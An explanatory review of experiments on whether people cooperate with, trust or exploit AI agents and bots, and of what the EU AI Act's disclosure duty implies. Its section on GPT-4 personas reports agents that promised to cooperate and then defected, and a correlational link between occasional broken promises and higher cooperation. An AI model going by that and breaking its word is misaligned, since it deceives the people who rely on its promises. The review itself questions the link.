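Even with icons on the screen, selectors did worse than if they had always invested in whoever wrote the longer reply. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the initial bias against bots partly explains this gap.

### Eighteen rounds instead of ten

Study 3 repeated both conditions with 18 rounds to see whether bots would eventually displace people. In the labelled groups, selectors again avoided bots at first and then moved towards them, but the share of rounds in which they invested in a person settled at around 40%. The average amount people returned did not fall significantly below the 10 points a selector needs to break even. However, human candidates earned significantly less in the second half of the game than in the first.

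In the second half, selectors in the unlabelled groups came to choose bots more often than people (50% of rounds versus 41%, p = 0.008), which Jiang and colleagues had not expected. This weakens the claim that people need labels to end up with the better partner. Over time, selectors can get some of the same benefit without labels, and the earnings advantage of labels was indeed smaller in Study 3 than in Study 2.

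Bots overtook people in both conditions, as selectors chose people less often in the second half than in the first. With labels, selectors chose bots instead. Without labels, they increasingly kept their points, so bots overtook people mainly because selectors chose people less often.

The withdrawal was small. Selectors in the unlabelled groups kept their points in about 9% of rounds in the second half of Study 3, less than the 14% average in the mixed groups of Study 1. Jiang and colleagues see the withdrawal as a warning about the long run, though the direction of the change supports that reading better than its size does.

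Human candidates' earnings also fell in the unlabelled groups of Study 3, so the drop in the labelled groups doesn't prove that labels harm people who compete with bots. Competing against generous rivals for eighteen rounds may be enough to lower people's earnings, with or without labels.

### Why wrong beliefs lead to withdrawal

A selector who sees no labels might expect everybody to return 12 points and update that estimate with a learning rate of 0.3. If she invests in a person who returns 5, her estimate drops to 9.9. This is just below the 10 points she can keep by not investing, so she doesn't invest in the next round, although a bot in the next pair would probably have returned 19. If she saw labels, the same experience would lower only her estimate for people. She would still expect 12 points from bots, so she would invest if the next pair included one.

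Expecting too much from partners can also lead selectors to opt out. A selector who expects 14 points and gets 8 has lost money and learned that her judgement is poor. If she can't tell which candidates will disappoint her, she may prefer a guaranteed 10 points to the chance of 14.

The data fit both accounts. In a regression by Jiang and colleagues, selectors kept their points more often when they expected low returns and when their predictions in the previous round had been further off. Selectors whose beliefs were less accurate overall also kept their points more often.

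These are correlations, and a careless player might both guess badly and invest rarely. Keeping the points was also sometimes the right decision, because people tended to return less as the game went on and some pairs contained only people. Investing in the wrong candidate was still the most common mistake in all conditions.

Outside the laboratory, withdrawal could last longer, because people who stop investing don't usually see what they have missed, as selectors did.

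### How human candidates responded

Human candidates did little to compete with the bots by returning more or writing more. In most conditions, their messages grew somewhat longer in the early rounds and then shorter towards the end. Jiang and colleagues suggest that candidates tried harder at first, then gave up when it brought no reward or got tired. In the labelled groups, writing longer messages could not have led anyone to mistake a human for a bot, because the labels showed which candidates were which.

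In the labelled groups of Study 2, selectors picked human candidates less often in the second half, but those candidates also returned less, so their earnings stayed about the same. For example, if selectors pick a candidate in half of his rounds and he returns 12 points each time, he earns an average of 9 points a round. If they pick him in only 45% of rounds, he earns the same by returning 10.

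Jiang and colleagues go further than the evidence when they describe the lower returns as a way of compensating for being selected less often. Candidates in the people-only groups of Study 1 also returned less in the second half, were less popular and earned about the same, although there were no bots in those groups. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge in the supplement that it is unclear whether lower returns caused the fall in selection or the other way round. Across the 15 labelled groups, people were more popular where they returned more (r = 0.62), which is consistent with either direction.

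Jiang and colleagues offer two explanations for why people did not compete harder. One is that the pressure was weak, because selectors misjudged the bots or avoided them at first. This may hold for the short games, but it does not fit the labelled groups of Study 3, where people still did not imitate their rivals even though selectors turned to bots and human earnings fell.

The other explanation is that players were anonymous, which left human candidates with only the weak incentive of a group reputation.

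A rough calculation shows how weak it is. Suppose that all five human candidates in a group return 12 points, that selectors always invest, and that they take the person half the time when they face one person and one bot. Let each extra point of expected return multiply a candidate's odds of being chosen by about 1.4, as in Study 1. If selectors know the average return of people exactly but can't tell individuals apart, a human candidate earns the following amounts:

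| This candidate returns | The other four people return | His earnings per round |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 9.0 |
| 14 | 14 | 9.4 |
| 14 | 12 | 8.3 |
| 12 | 14 | 10.3 |

All five would gain if each returned 2 points more, but each does better by letting the others return more. This prisoner's dilemma among the human candidates makes the second explanation plausible, although none of the three studies tested it by letting candidates build individual reputations. Jiang and colleagues propose letting candidates talk as a group, which might allow them to agree on higher returns.

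### An experiment in which people did not unlearn the bias

Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) reached a more pessimistic conclusion about labels in an older experiment, reported in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*. They had 698 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each with the same partner for at least 50 rounds. The partner was either another person or a bot. The experimenters told about half of the participants truthfully which it was and told the rest the opposite.

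| Actual partner | Participants told "human" | Participants told "bot" |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 170 | 180 |
| Bot | 160 | 188 |

The design separates how a partner behaves from what participants believe it is. The bots ran on S++, a learning algorithm that does not use a language model, and they sent no messages in this experiment. S++ rewards cooperation, forgives occasional lapses and punishes prolonged defection.

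Participants cooperated in 46% of their decisions with bots and 41% with people, regardless of what they believed about the partner. The bots' advantage grew over the game because cooperation between people declined while cooperation with bots held steady. But participants who thought they were playing with a bot cooperated about ten percentage points less, which cancelled the advantage. Bots that passed as people did better than real people, while correctly labelled bots did worse for most of the game. Labelled bots matched real people by the end only because cooperation between people had fallen so far.

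The partner's supposed identity made no clear difference to cooperation in the first round. The gap became significant in the second, even between participants whose partners had made the same opening move, and persisted for the rest of the 50 rounds. It probably cost participants money, since those who cooperated more tended to earn more, with both people and bots.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues then tried to correct the bias by telling another 190 participants, before a game with a labelled bot, that people do better if they treat the bot as if it were human. These participants behaved much like those who hadn't been told this. In Scientific American's *People Don’t Learn to Trust Bots*, the computer scientist Talal Rahwan, a senior member of the team, says they had hoped people would get past their distrust, but "no matter what the algorithm did, people just stuck to their prejudice."

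### Why the two experiments disagree

Labelled bots were at a disadvantage early on in both experiments, but experience overcame it only in the newer one. Lack of time can't explain the difference, because participants in the older experiment had 50 rounds with one partner, while selectors in the newer one began to favour bots after only about five rounds with changing partners.

People have different incentives to act on what they learn in the two games. A selector who learns that bots are generous can earn more by choosing them. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player who learns that her partner is cooperative can benefit from cooperating too, but she can also gain by defecting, at least until her partner punishes her. People may therefore cooperate less with a known bot because they are more willing to take advantage of a machine, even if their beliefs about it are correct. The failed advice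 also suggests this, since telling participants that cooperation pays should have helped at least a little if they had merely lacked information.

Selectors could also compare people and bots directly, often in the same round. Participants in the older experiment had only one partner, so those paired with a labelled bot never saw that it would have been harder to sustain cooperation with a person.

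The bots also differed in how they responded to people's behaviour. GPT-4o, which had no record of earlier rounds, stayed generous however selectors had treated it. S++ adapts to its partner through an "aspiration level", the payoff it aims for. This level starts at the value of mutual cooperation and falls when players defect, which makes S++ less likely to try for mutual cooperation. It fell further in games with people who knew they were playing a bot. Players who distrusted S++ could therefore make it less cooperative, and so confirm their distrust.

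Finally, the bots in the selection game had a larger advantage for participants to discover. They returned about 7 points more than people on a stake of 10, whereas S++ raised cooperation by 5 percentage points overall. People may also have become used to dealing with machines as chatbots spread in the years between the experiments. Neither team varied these features one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown. The difference in incentives is probably important, because it best explains why information alone changed nothing in the older experiment.

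### What the EU requires

The European Union now requires the kind of disclosure that these experiments tested. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people, such as chatbots, AI agents and voice assistants, to design them so that people learn they are dealing with an AI system. *AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) Transparency Obligations*, a guide by the law firm William Fry, notes a narrow exception for cases where this is obvious. An AI agent that answers a shop owner's advertisement for a translator would normally have to disclose that it is an AI.

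The duty in Article 50(1) has applied since 2 August 2026, although amendments adopted in July 2026 postponed other parts of the Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moves the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It also gives providers until 2 December 2026 to comply with Article 50(2), on marking AI-generated content, if their systems generate text, images, audio or video and were on the market before 2 August. AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, confirms in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* that this extra time does not cover systems that interact directly with people.

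The European Commission published guidelines on these duties on 20 July. Its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) explains that the guidelines will apply only once they are formally adopted, after all translations are ready. The duties in the Act do not depend on that adoption.

### What the experiments imply for a duty to disclose

Results from the selection game partly support a duty to disclose AI agents. Labels improved selectors' beliefs about bots and brought their earnings closer to the maximum possible. Because assignment was random, it is hard to attribute these improvements to anything else. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the long-term benefits of disclosure may outweigh its short-term drawbacks, particularly when people deal with AI repeatedly and get feedback.

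Article 50(1) requires AI agents to be labelled but does not give customers feedback on how those agents perform. A customer who orders one translation a year may turn down an agent because it is labelled, even though it would have served her well, and never gain enough experience with agents to change her mind.

The label in the experiment was also unusually informative, because all the bots ran on the same model. In a real market, honest and dishonest agents alike would carry the label "this is an AI system". If half of all agents returned 19 points and the other half nothing, the average return would be 9.5, and a selector who knew only that a candidate was an AI agent would do better to keep her 10 points. She would also need to know which company ran the agent or which model it used.

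A provider that reveals its agent is a bot may lose customers at once, while the later gains go partly to customers and partly to other providers whose agents benefit from the good reputation of bots. A provider that expects to meet each customer only once therefore has a reason not to disclose this. This is an argument for compulsory disclosure, provided that honest agents are common enough for bots to have a good reputation.

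Neither experiment tested whether labels achieve the law's main purpose, which SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations* (2026) describes as helping people recognise AI and reducing the risk of deception and manipulation. The bots in the selection game kept their promises, and S++ could not make any. Results from cooperative bots can't show whether labels would be more useful against an agent that tries to manipulate people or would make no difference.

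The case for disclosure can also rest on rights and dignity rather than earnings. Mittelstadt, a researcher quoted in Nature Middle East's (2019) report on the older experiment, hopes people will have a right to know by default that they are dealing with a bot, at least where the interaction could cause material or psychological harm. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues compare hiding bots to auditioning orchestra musicians behind a screen. The screen makes hiring fairer and more effective, whereas hiding a bot may improve cooperation but reduce respect and dignity. They argue that only the people who deal with bots can decide whether to accept this trade-off, and that these people would have to agree to a general policy in advance, because asking permission in a particular conversation would reveal the bot.

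Virginia Dignum, an AI ethics researcher at Umeå University who did not take part in the study, told Scientific American that people should be able to find out after an interaction whether they had dealt with a bot. She added that when she asks customer service a simple question, she just wants the answer.

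## Cooperation with an assigned machine partner when nobody can talk

People who are wary of bots can pick a human partner when they have a choice, and candidates' messages may sway them either way. Experimenters can remove both influences by assigning partners and forbidding messages, then observe how people treat a machine. Most of the machines in these experiments were far simpler than GPT-4o, and some were only a label on the screen, because the experimenters wanted to learn how people act when they believe their partner is a machine.

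### Expecting cooperation and taking advantage of it

People might cooperate less with a machine because they expect it to be selfish, or because they expect it to cooperate and are more willing to take advantage of it than of a person. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) tested these two explanations against each other in nine experiments. Each participant played one game, once, with an anonymous person or an AI agent. The agent was a program that imitated how people play the same game, not a language model.

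One of the games was a simplified trust game. The first mover could end the game at once, which gave both players 30 points, or leave the decision to the second mover. The second mover then either gave both players 70 points or took 100 and left the first mover with nothing. Each point was worth two cents, so the second mover could earn an extra 60 cents by being selfish.

First movers trusted people and AI agents about equally often (74% and 78%), but 75% of second movers reciprocated a person's trust and only 34% reciprocated an AI agent's. Second movers already knew that their partner had cooperated, so distrust can't explain this gap. Most had also expected cooperation beforehand, with 83% predicting it from the AI agent and 79% from a person.

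Karpus and colleagues also used the prisoner's dilemma and two related games. In Chicken, mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, so a player does better to cooperate if the partner is going to defect. In Stag Hunt, each player gets 100 points if both cooperate, and a defector gets 50 whatever the partner does. A player who defects against a cooperative partner scores more than the partner but less than if both had cooperated.

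| Game and role | Gain from defecting if the partner cooperates | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first mover | −40 | 74% | 78% |
| Stag Hunt | −50 | 86% | 80% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | +30 | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | +30 | 69% | 56% |
| Trust game, second mover | +30 | 75% | 34% |

People cooperated significantly less with the machine only in games where they could gain by exploiting its cooperation. The small difference in Stag Hunt could be due to chance, which suggests that people were not simply trying to beat the machine. The evidence for a difference is weaker in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken than in the trust game. Karpus and colleagues used one-sided tests, which count only a difference in the predicted direction, and two-sided tests would put the p-values for those two games just above the usual 5% threshold.

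In four follow-up experiments, Karpus and colleagues told half the participants that the AI agent earned money for the institution it represented. Second movers in the trust game still exploited the agent more than they exploited people, but the results for Chicken were less clear.

The last experiment used a new game in which the partner takes a risk for the participant's sake, with no chance of earning more by doing so. The participant then decides whether to split $2 evenly or keep it all. When the partner was a person, 43% of participants split the money, compared with 22% when the partner was an AI agent. Participants who kept everything reported feeling much less guilty if their partner was an AI agent.

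### Changing only the label

Two later experiments kept the partner the same and changed what participants believed about it. For *When Trust Collides* (2025), Jiang, Yang and colleagues, a team unrelated to the one behind the selection game, had 30 young adults play 150 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, 50 with each of three supposed partners. Participants thought they were playing a person, a rule-based program and a language model in turn, but all three were GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model. Participants cooperated in 54.0% of rounds with the "person", 47.5% with the "rule-based program" and 47.7% with the "language model".

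The machine label reduced cooperation by about 6 points on average, whichever kind of machine participants thought they had. This is weak evidence because there were only 30 participants, and the pattern differed between men and women. Men cooperated much more with the supposed person than with either machine, whereas women cooperated most with the supposed rule-based program. The model could also respond to each participant's moves, so its behaviour may have differed between the labels.

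In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025) recruited 402 people in the UK to play ten single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each round was supposedly with a new partner, but there were no real partners and the moves were random. Participants first played one round with a "human" and one with a "bot". In the other eight rounds, the partner was labelled as a human or an AI with one of four gender descriptions (male, female, non-binary, or not identifying with a gender). Participants also predicted their partner's move in each round.

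Participants cooperated almost as often with AI partners as with human ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. Their predictions tell more. The following shares come from multiplying the defection rates by the reported split of motives:

| Share of all decisions | Partner labelled human | Partner labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 50.7% | 47.8% |
| Defected, expecting the partner to cooperate | 14.7% | 21.5% |
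| Defected, expecting the partner to defect | 34.6% | 30.7% |

Exploitation was about 7 percentage points more common against AI partners, while defection by people who expected their partner to defect was about 4 points less common. These changes nearly cancelled out, so cooperation rates alone would not have shown the difference.

A partner's gender label affected cooperation more than whether the partner was human or AI. Participants cooperated with 58.6% of partners labelled female and 39.7% of those labelled male, and the female label drew more cooperation for both humans and AI. When participants defected against "male" partners, it was mostly because they expected those partners to defect, while nearly half of the defections against "female" partners were attempts to exploit them. Participants cooperated significantly less with AI than with humans only when the partner was labelled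 female (55.0% against 62.2%). This was one of four comparisons, so the difference may be due to chance.

Bazazi and colleagues suggest that the gender labels may have made the AI partners seem more human, which would explain why overall cooperation fell so little. The drop may also have been small because some participants, after meeting ten different partners in quick succession, doubted that the "humans" were real.

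### One round and many rounds

When two players meet repeatedly, neither can exploit the other without consequences. *Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025), a laboratory study from Universitat Jaume I in Spain, compared single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with games that had a limited number of rounds. Each participant's partner was another person or an artificial agent that acted like a human and on behalf of one. The paper's summary does not describe the agent as a language model.

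Participants were as likely to cooperate with the agent as with a person in single rounds, but less likely to in the repeated games. Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues also recorded participants' beliefs, and found that those who expected cooperation were more likely to exploit an artificial agent than a person. They did so even though the agent was acting on somebody's behalf, as an AI agent normally is when a company or a customer sends it to make a deal.

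The single-round result conflicts with that of Karpus and colleagues, who found that people cooperated less with machines in a single prisoner's dilemma. The agent in the Spanish experiment acted for a human, so cheating it may have felt more like cheating a person. That alone would not explain why participants treated the agent worse once the game was repeated.

### From bots to people

*Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025) examined whether dealing with a bot changes how people treat the next person they meet. In two experiments with 4,171 Americans, each participant played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a partner described as a robot or a person. The partner was always a simple program following one of four rules: always cooperate, always defect, choose at random, or "tit for tat" (cooperate first, then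 copy the other player's previous move). Participants then played ten rounds with a real person.

Participants cooperated less with a partner they believed to be a bot, and then cooperated less with the next person too. Having a "bot" as the first partner multiplied the odds of cooperating with that person by 0.48 in the first experiment and 0.74 in the second. If participants cooperated half the time after a human partner, they would cooperate about 32% and 43% of the time, respectively, after a "bot".

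The second figure is more trustworthy. In the first experiment, Harrell and Traeger paired people who had been through the same treatment, so two players who had both become less cooperative could make each other even less so. Participants who had previously played with a bot were also more likely to suspect that their new partner wasn't real. In the second experiment, they paired people regardless of earlier treatment, and this difference in suspicion disappeared.

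Participants also cooperated more with the next person if their earlier partner had played tit for tat or always cooperated than if it had played at random, although in the second experiment this effect faded within about five rounds. If the earlier partner had always defected, they cooperated less than after a random one, and this effect appeared after a few rounds and lasted. Both effects were about as strong when participants thought the earlier partner was a bot as when they thought it was human.

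A cooperative bot can therefore teach people to cooperate with each other, but a partner they believe is human teaches this without the accompanying loss. Men and women reacted alike to the bot label, which gives reason to doubt the gender differences among participants in the much smaller GPT-4 Turbo experiment. Harrell and Traeger caution that their bots could not talk and that a conversational system might have different effects.

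### Distrust, guilt and retaliation

Of the explanations for the machine penalty, distrust is the most obvious but has the least support from these experiments. In the games of Karpus and colleagues, participants expected about as much cooperation from machines as from people. In the study by Bazazi and colleagues, participants defected out of pessimism about their partner less often when the partner was an AI. Distrust may still play a small part. In Stag Hunt, people who predicted cooperation from an AI agent were less confident than those who predicted it from a person, and slightly fewer of them took the risk of cooperating.

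People's beliefs about machines can also change without affecting how they act. Verginer, Vaccario and Ronzani (2025), in *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions*, had 1,997 people each play with 20 scripted bots in a game that rewards players for choosing the less popular option. They told only some participants that the other players were bots. Those participants held different beliefs about the other players, but their cooperation differed from that of the uninformed participants by only about one percentage point. The penalty may not have appeared because participants faced a group of 20 and had no single partner to treat well or badly.

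A lack of guilt fits the single-round results better. In Charness and Dufwenberg's model, a person keeps faith when γτ exceeds 0.4, where γ is his sensitivity to guilt and τ is how sure he is that his partner is counting on him. Someone whose γ is 1 towards people but 0.3 towards machines may keep faith with a person but never with a machine, because γτ is at most 0.3 even when he is certain that the machine is counting on him.

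Evidence from Japan supports this explanation. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, repeated the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people there and compared them with the 604 American participants in the earlier study. The Japanese participants cooperated equally with machines and people, although the researchers had predicted that they would also exploit the AI agent. They felt as bad about exploiting a machine as a person, whereas the Americans felt bad only about exploiting people. The comparison shows that people don't cooperate less with machines everywhere, but it doesn't prove that guilt explains the difference, because the two countries can differ in many other ways.

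In Harrell and Traeger's data, feelings seem to explain only part of the effect. Participants reported less empathy for a partner they believed to be a bot. Taking empathy into account weakened the carry-over to the next person, but only from an odds ratio of 0.74 to 0.82.

People may also feel little guilt about cheating a machine because they think it costs nobody anything. Whether that is true depends on where the machine's earnings go. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project* page summarises an experiment in which von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis found that people who had no information about a machine's payoffs formed self-serving beliefs and showed it little consideration. This can't be the only reason, because participants also exploited agents that earned money for an institution or acted for a person.

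Guilt has trouble with the Spanish results, because it should reduce cooperation in a single round as much as in a longer game. A belief that machines won't retaliate would have exactly the opposite pattern: it matters only if there is a next round. Take the payoffs that Karpus and colleagues used in the prisoner's dilemma, and suppose that a cheated partner either carries on cooperating or retaliates once, so that both players defect in the next round. Cheating brings 100 points instead of 70, a gain of 30. Retaliation brings 30 points instead of 70, a loss of 40. If *q* is the probability of retaliation, cheating pays when

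30 > 40*q*, that is, when *q* < 0.75.

A player who is sure that a person would retaliate, but thinks a machine is only 50% likely to, should cooperate with the person and cheat the machine. She may do this even if she would feel equally guilty about cheating either one.

The S++ experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues also fits this account, since the penalty became clear only from the second round. But experience should correct a mistaken belief about retaliation, and the penalty in that experiment lasted for 50 rounds. A tit-for-tat partner retaliates immediately, yet in Harrell and Traeger's second experiment the bot label reduced cooperation with it more than with a partner that played at random.

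People can also take a machine's future moves into account. Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) replaced human opponents with learning algorithms in a prisoner's dilemma that had no fixed end. The theoretical threshold for cooperation predicted people's behaviour better when the algorithm maximised profit. If people generally believed that machines ignored how others treated them, the threshold should have predicted their behaviour worse in that case.

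On balance, reduced guilt best explains why people cooperate less with machines, particularly in the case of second movers who had nothing to fear from their partner. Expectations about retaliation may also contribute in longer games, but testing this would require asking players what they think a machine will do after they cheat it.

### Choosing a partner and exploiting one

In the selection game, the selector moves first. If she expects a generous return, she does best for herself by investing, and she has no later move in which to take advantage of the candidate's generosity. Her willingness to choose a bot is therefore no evidence of how she would treat it if she had such a move.

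The prisoner's dilemma does give players that opportunity. Suppose a player could choose either a person or a machine as her partner for a single round with the payoffs above, and expects either one to cooperate. Suppose also that exploiting the person would make her feel guilt as bad as losing 50 points, while exploiting the machine would cause her no guilt.

| Partner | Value to her of cooperating | Value to her of defecting |
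|---|---|---|
| Person | 70 | 100 − 50 = 50 |
| Machine | 70 | 100 |

She would cooperate with the person and defect against the machine. She would choose the machine as her partner because she can exploit it without feeling bad, which makes it worth 100 to her, compared with 70 for the person. None of the experiments with assigned partners tested this prediction, but it follows from what their participants did and felt.

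A customer can be in either position, depending on when she pays. The shop owner who pays for her translation in advance is like the selector and can only hope for good work. If she pays on delivery, she is like the second mover in the trust game. She might pick the AI agent because she expects it to be reliable, and then dispute its bill more readily than a freelancer's.

Selectors could not exploit anybody, so the lack of guilt does not explain why they avoided labelled bots in their first few rounds. First movers in the trust game could not exploit anybody either, but they showed no such reluctance towards AI agents. They had only one possible partner, though, so trusting the machine never meant turning down a person.

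## Conversation, promises and broken promises with an AI partner

A machine that can send messages can propose a plan, promise to follow it and threaten to retaliate if its partner cheats, instead of revealing its plans only through its moves. Promises between people increase cooperation even though they aren't binding. They may not have this effect with a machine, because people may not believe the machine's promises and may feel free to break their own.

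### Preset phrases from a learning program

Machines used cheap talk in experiments before language models could hold a conversation. In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) tested S++, the learning algorithm that Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues later used. S++ chooses among ready-made strategies and switches when its payoffs fall short of its aspiration level. Without messages, people and S++ reached mutual cooperation in fewer than 30% of rounds across four repeated games, and pairs of people also often failed to cooperate.

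Crandall and colleagues then gave the program a set of preset phrases and called the new version S#. Each of its strategies is a simple plan, such as cooperating until the partner cheats, so the program could select phrases that described its current plan. It also took its partner's proposals into account when it chose a strategy.

In the final test, 66 people played three repeated games, one of them the prisoner's dilemma, with each other and with the program S#. Messages roughly doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, whether people played with each other or with S#. S# sent more threats and hostile remarks than people did, and less praise, but players found its messages about as useful as those from people.

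Pairs of S# cooperated more than pairs of people or mixed pairs. Crandall and colleagues attribute this to many people abandoning cooperation after it was well established, which nearly always cost them money, and to a sizeable share breaking their commitments. S# rarely did either, and it based its messages on the plan it was about to carry out. They estimate that pairs of people could have done almost as well as pairs of S# if they had been as loyal and honest as S#.

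Participants were not shown their partner's identity, and many could not tell S# from a person. The experiment therefore shows that a machine can build cooperation with words, but not that it can do so when people know it is a machine. *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2023) reports that about 60% to 80% of participants proposed, promised and chose cooperation when their partner proposed it and kept its promises, whether that partner was a person or an AI.

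### Three personas for one language model

In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested labelled partners on a larger scale. Their 1,152 participants, students in three Chinese cities, played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each round. Before every choice, the two players sent each other two messages. Half of the participants knew whether their partners were "humans" or "intelligent machines", and the rest knew only that a partner could be either.

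Each player earned 70 points if both cooperated and 40 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 80 and the other player earned 10.

The machines ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 with one of three personas, whose instructions appear in the preprint *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024). The cooperative agent was to maximise both players' payoffs, and the selfish agent only its own. The fair agent was to maximise its own payoff while also caring about fairness, putting its own interests somewhat ahead of its partner's. The instructions did not specify which move an agent should make or whether it should keep its promises. In play, cooperative agents almost always cooperated, fair agents usually did, and selfish agents usually defected.

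The table compares people who knew they were playing machines with people who knew they were playing other people.

| Partner | Shortfall in people's cooperation (standard deviations) | Chance that a participant cooperated less than one with human partners | Agreements people would break if they broke half of those with other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | (none) | (none) | 50% |
| Fair agent | 0.11 | about even | 61% |
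| Cooperative agent | 0.52 | 65% | 73% |
| Selfish agent | 0.97 | 73% | 83% |

The middle column converts the reported test statistics into a comparison of two participants drawn at random, with ties split evenly. The last column illustrates the reported effect sizes for broken agreements (Cohen's *h* of 0.23, 0.47 and 0.72) by applying them to an assumed starting point of 50%.

Fair agents were the only machines with which people cooperated about as much as with other people, and the small shortfall could be due to chance. But people broke agreements with every kind of machine, including fair agents, more often than with other people, so a machine penalty remained in promise-keeping. People reached agreements with fair agents more often than with any other partner, which probably made up for some of the broken ones. The effect size of 0.20 relative to human pairs corresponds to, for example,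 an agreement rate of 60% instead of 50%, or 87% instead of 80%.

Participants rated fair and cooperative agents as more trustworthy, likeable and fair than participants in the all-human condition rated their partners, so a low opinion of the machines does not explain the broken promises. Participants trusted these agents but did not treat them well, just as people in the silent games exploited machines they expected to cooperate.

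Participants who saw no labels also cooperated less with cooperative agents than with people, so the agents' behaviour, rather than their being machines, may explain the result. People may exploit any partner who never defects, human or machine. But participants may also have guessed that they were playing a machine, so a better test would include human partners who always cooperate.

The design is further limited because each condition ran in only two sessions and every participant also played ten rounds without messages, either before or after the rounds reported here.

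### Does breaking promises help?

Wang and colleagues go on to link the fair agents' success to their occasional broken promises. They fitted a curve to the cooperation rates of all participants with machine partners. If *b* is the share of promises that the agents broke, people's cooperation depends on

2.87*b* − 9.65*b*² + 5.96*b*³.

Taken at face value, this expression is 0 for agents that keep all their promises, rises to 0.24 when they break about 18% of them, and falls to −0.89 when they break 90%. On the model's scale, the gain from breaking a few promises is about a fifth of the loss from going on to break most of them.

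The curve combines three personas, which fall on different parts of it. Cooperative agents broke hardly any promises, fair agents some and selfish agents most, so the curve is largely a comparison between personas. The personas also differed in other ways, any of which could have produced the rise in the curve. For instance, participants found the cooperative agents' messages clearer and more courteous than the fair agents', but reached fewer agreements with the cooperative agents.

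Self-interest can't explain the rise. Let *p* be the chance that the partner cooperates. Defecting gains a player 10 points if the partner cooperates and 30 if the partner defects, so on average it gains

10*p* + 30(1 − *p*) = 30 − 20*p*.

A player gains 10 points by defecting against an agent that always cooperates and 14 by defecting against one that cooperates 80% of the time, so a player who cares only about money has more reason to defect against the less reliable agent.

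Wang and colleagues suggest instead that people are willing to cooperate with partners who withdraw cooperation when it isn't returned, and that fair agents behave most like this. Expert raters who read the agents' written reasoning concluded that fair agents broke promises mainly to avoid a risk or an unequal outcome, and selfish agents mostly for gain. Participants never saw this reasoning, only that some machines had promised to cooperate and then defected.

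Another possibility is that fair agents led participants to believe that other people were cooperating. Participants with fair agents gave the highest estimates of how often others cooperated, even higher than participants in the all-human condition. These estimates also predicted a person's own cooperation better than anything else in the questionnaire. But participants answered after the game, so those who had cooperated may have assumed that others had too.

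Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their findings are correlational. An experimenter could test whether broken promises help by keeping the agent's persona and messages the same and randomly varying how often it breaks its word. Until someone does this, the result is no reason to build agents that break promises. It does show that unconditional generosity was not enough to make people treat a machine as well as they treated each other.

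### One conversation with the same partner

People who meet a partner only once have no reason to worry about retaliation. Chowdhury Anwar and Konstantinos Georgalos made retaliation possible in *Playing Against the Machine* by having 234 students at two British universities each play seven repeated games. Each game had an 80% chance of continuing after every round. Three groups knew that their partner was an AI chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and had no memory of earlier games. One of these groups could not chat, one chatted once before each game, and one chatted before every round. A fourth group played with other people and chatted before every round.

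Each player earned 30 points per round if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 and the cooperator earned 0.

To see how cooperation can last, suppose both players follow a strategy called "grim trigger", which means cooperating until someone defects and defecting from then on. Let δ be the chance of another round. A player who always cooperates expects to earn

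30 + 30δ + 30δ² + … = 30/(1 − δ).

A player who defects now gets 37 once and 17 in every later round:

37 + 17δ + 17δ² + … = 37 + 17δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good when 30 ≥ 37(1 − δ) + 17δ, which simplifies to

δ ≥ (37 − 30)/(37 − 17) = 0.35.

With δ = 0.8, cooperating is worth 150 points and defecting is worth 105. Steady cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, a situation in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Constant defection is also an equilibrium, so each player has to guess which strategy the other will follow.

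A player doesn't need to be very optimistic about her partner to gain from cooperating. Suppose she thinks her partner follows grim trigger with probability *p* and otherwise always defects. She earns 68 + 82*p* points on average if she also follows grim trigger, and 85 + 20*p* if she always defects, so she should cooperate if *p* is above about 27%. A short conversation can easily make her that confident.

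| Partner and chat | Rounds in which people cooperated | Games in which cooperation broke down | Breakdowns in which the person defected first |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 49% | 64.3% | 99.6% |
| AI, one chat before each game | 84% | 26.8% | 81.5% |
| AI, chat before every round | 85% | 31.7% | 95.0% |
| Person, chat before every round | 76% | | |

A single conversation raised cooperation with the AI by 35 percentage points, and further conversations added almost nothing. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that there was little room for improvement, because the AI started by cooperating in about 90% or more of games in every condition and rarely defected first. The change was in people's behavior, since those who could not chat often defected against an AI that usually started by cooperating.

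With chat before every round, people cooperated about 8 points more with the AI than with another person. The difference was borderline significant (p = 0.051) and shrank to 3 points in the last three games, so the safest conclusion is that people cooperated about equally with both.

The comparison between partners is imperfect because people had 120 seconds to chat with the AI, to allow for the model's delays, but only 40 seconds to chat with each other. The two AI groups with chat also played in Lancaster, while the other two groups played in Birmingham. The difference in laboratory could explain a gap of 8 points, but probably not a jump of 35. No group of people played each other without chat, so the experiment shows that no machine penalty appeared when people could chat, but not that chat removed one.

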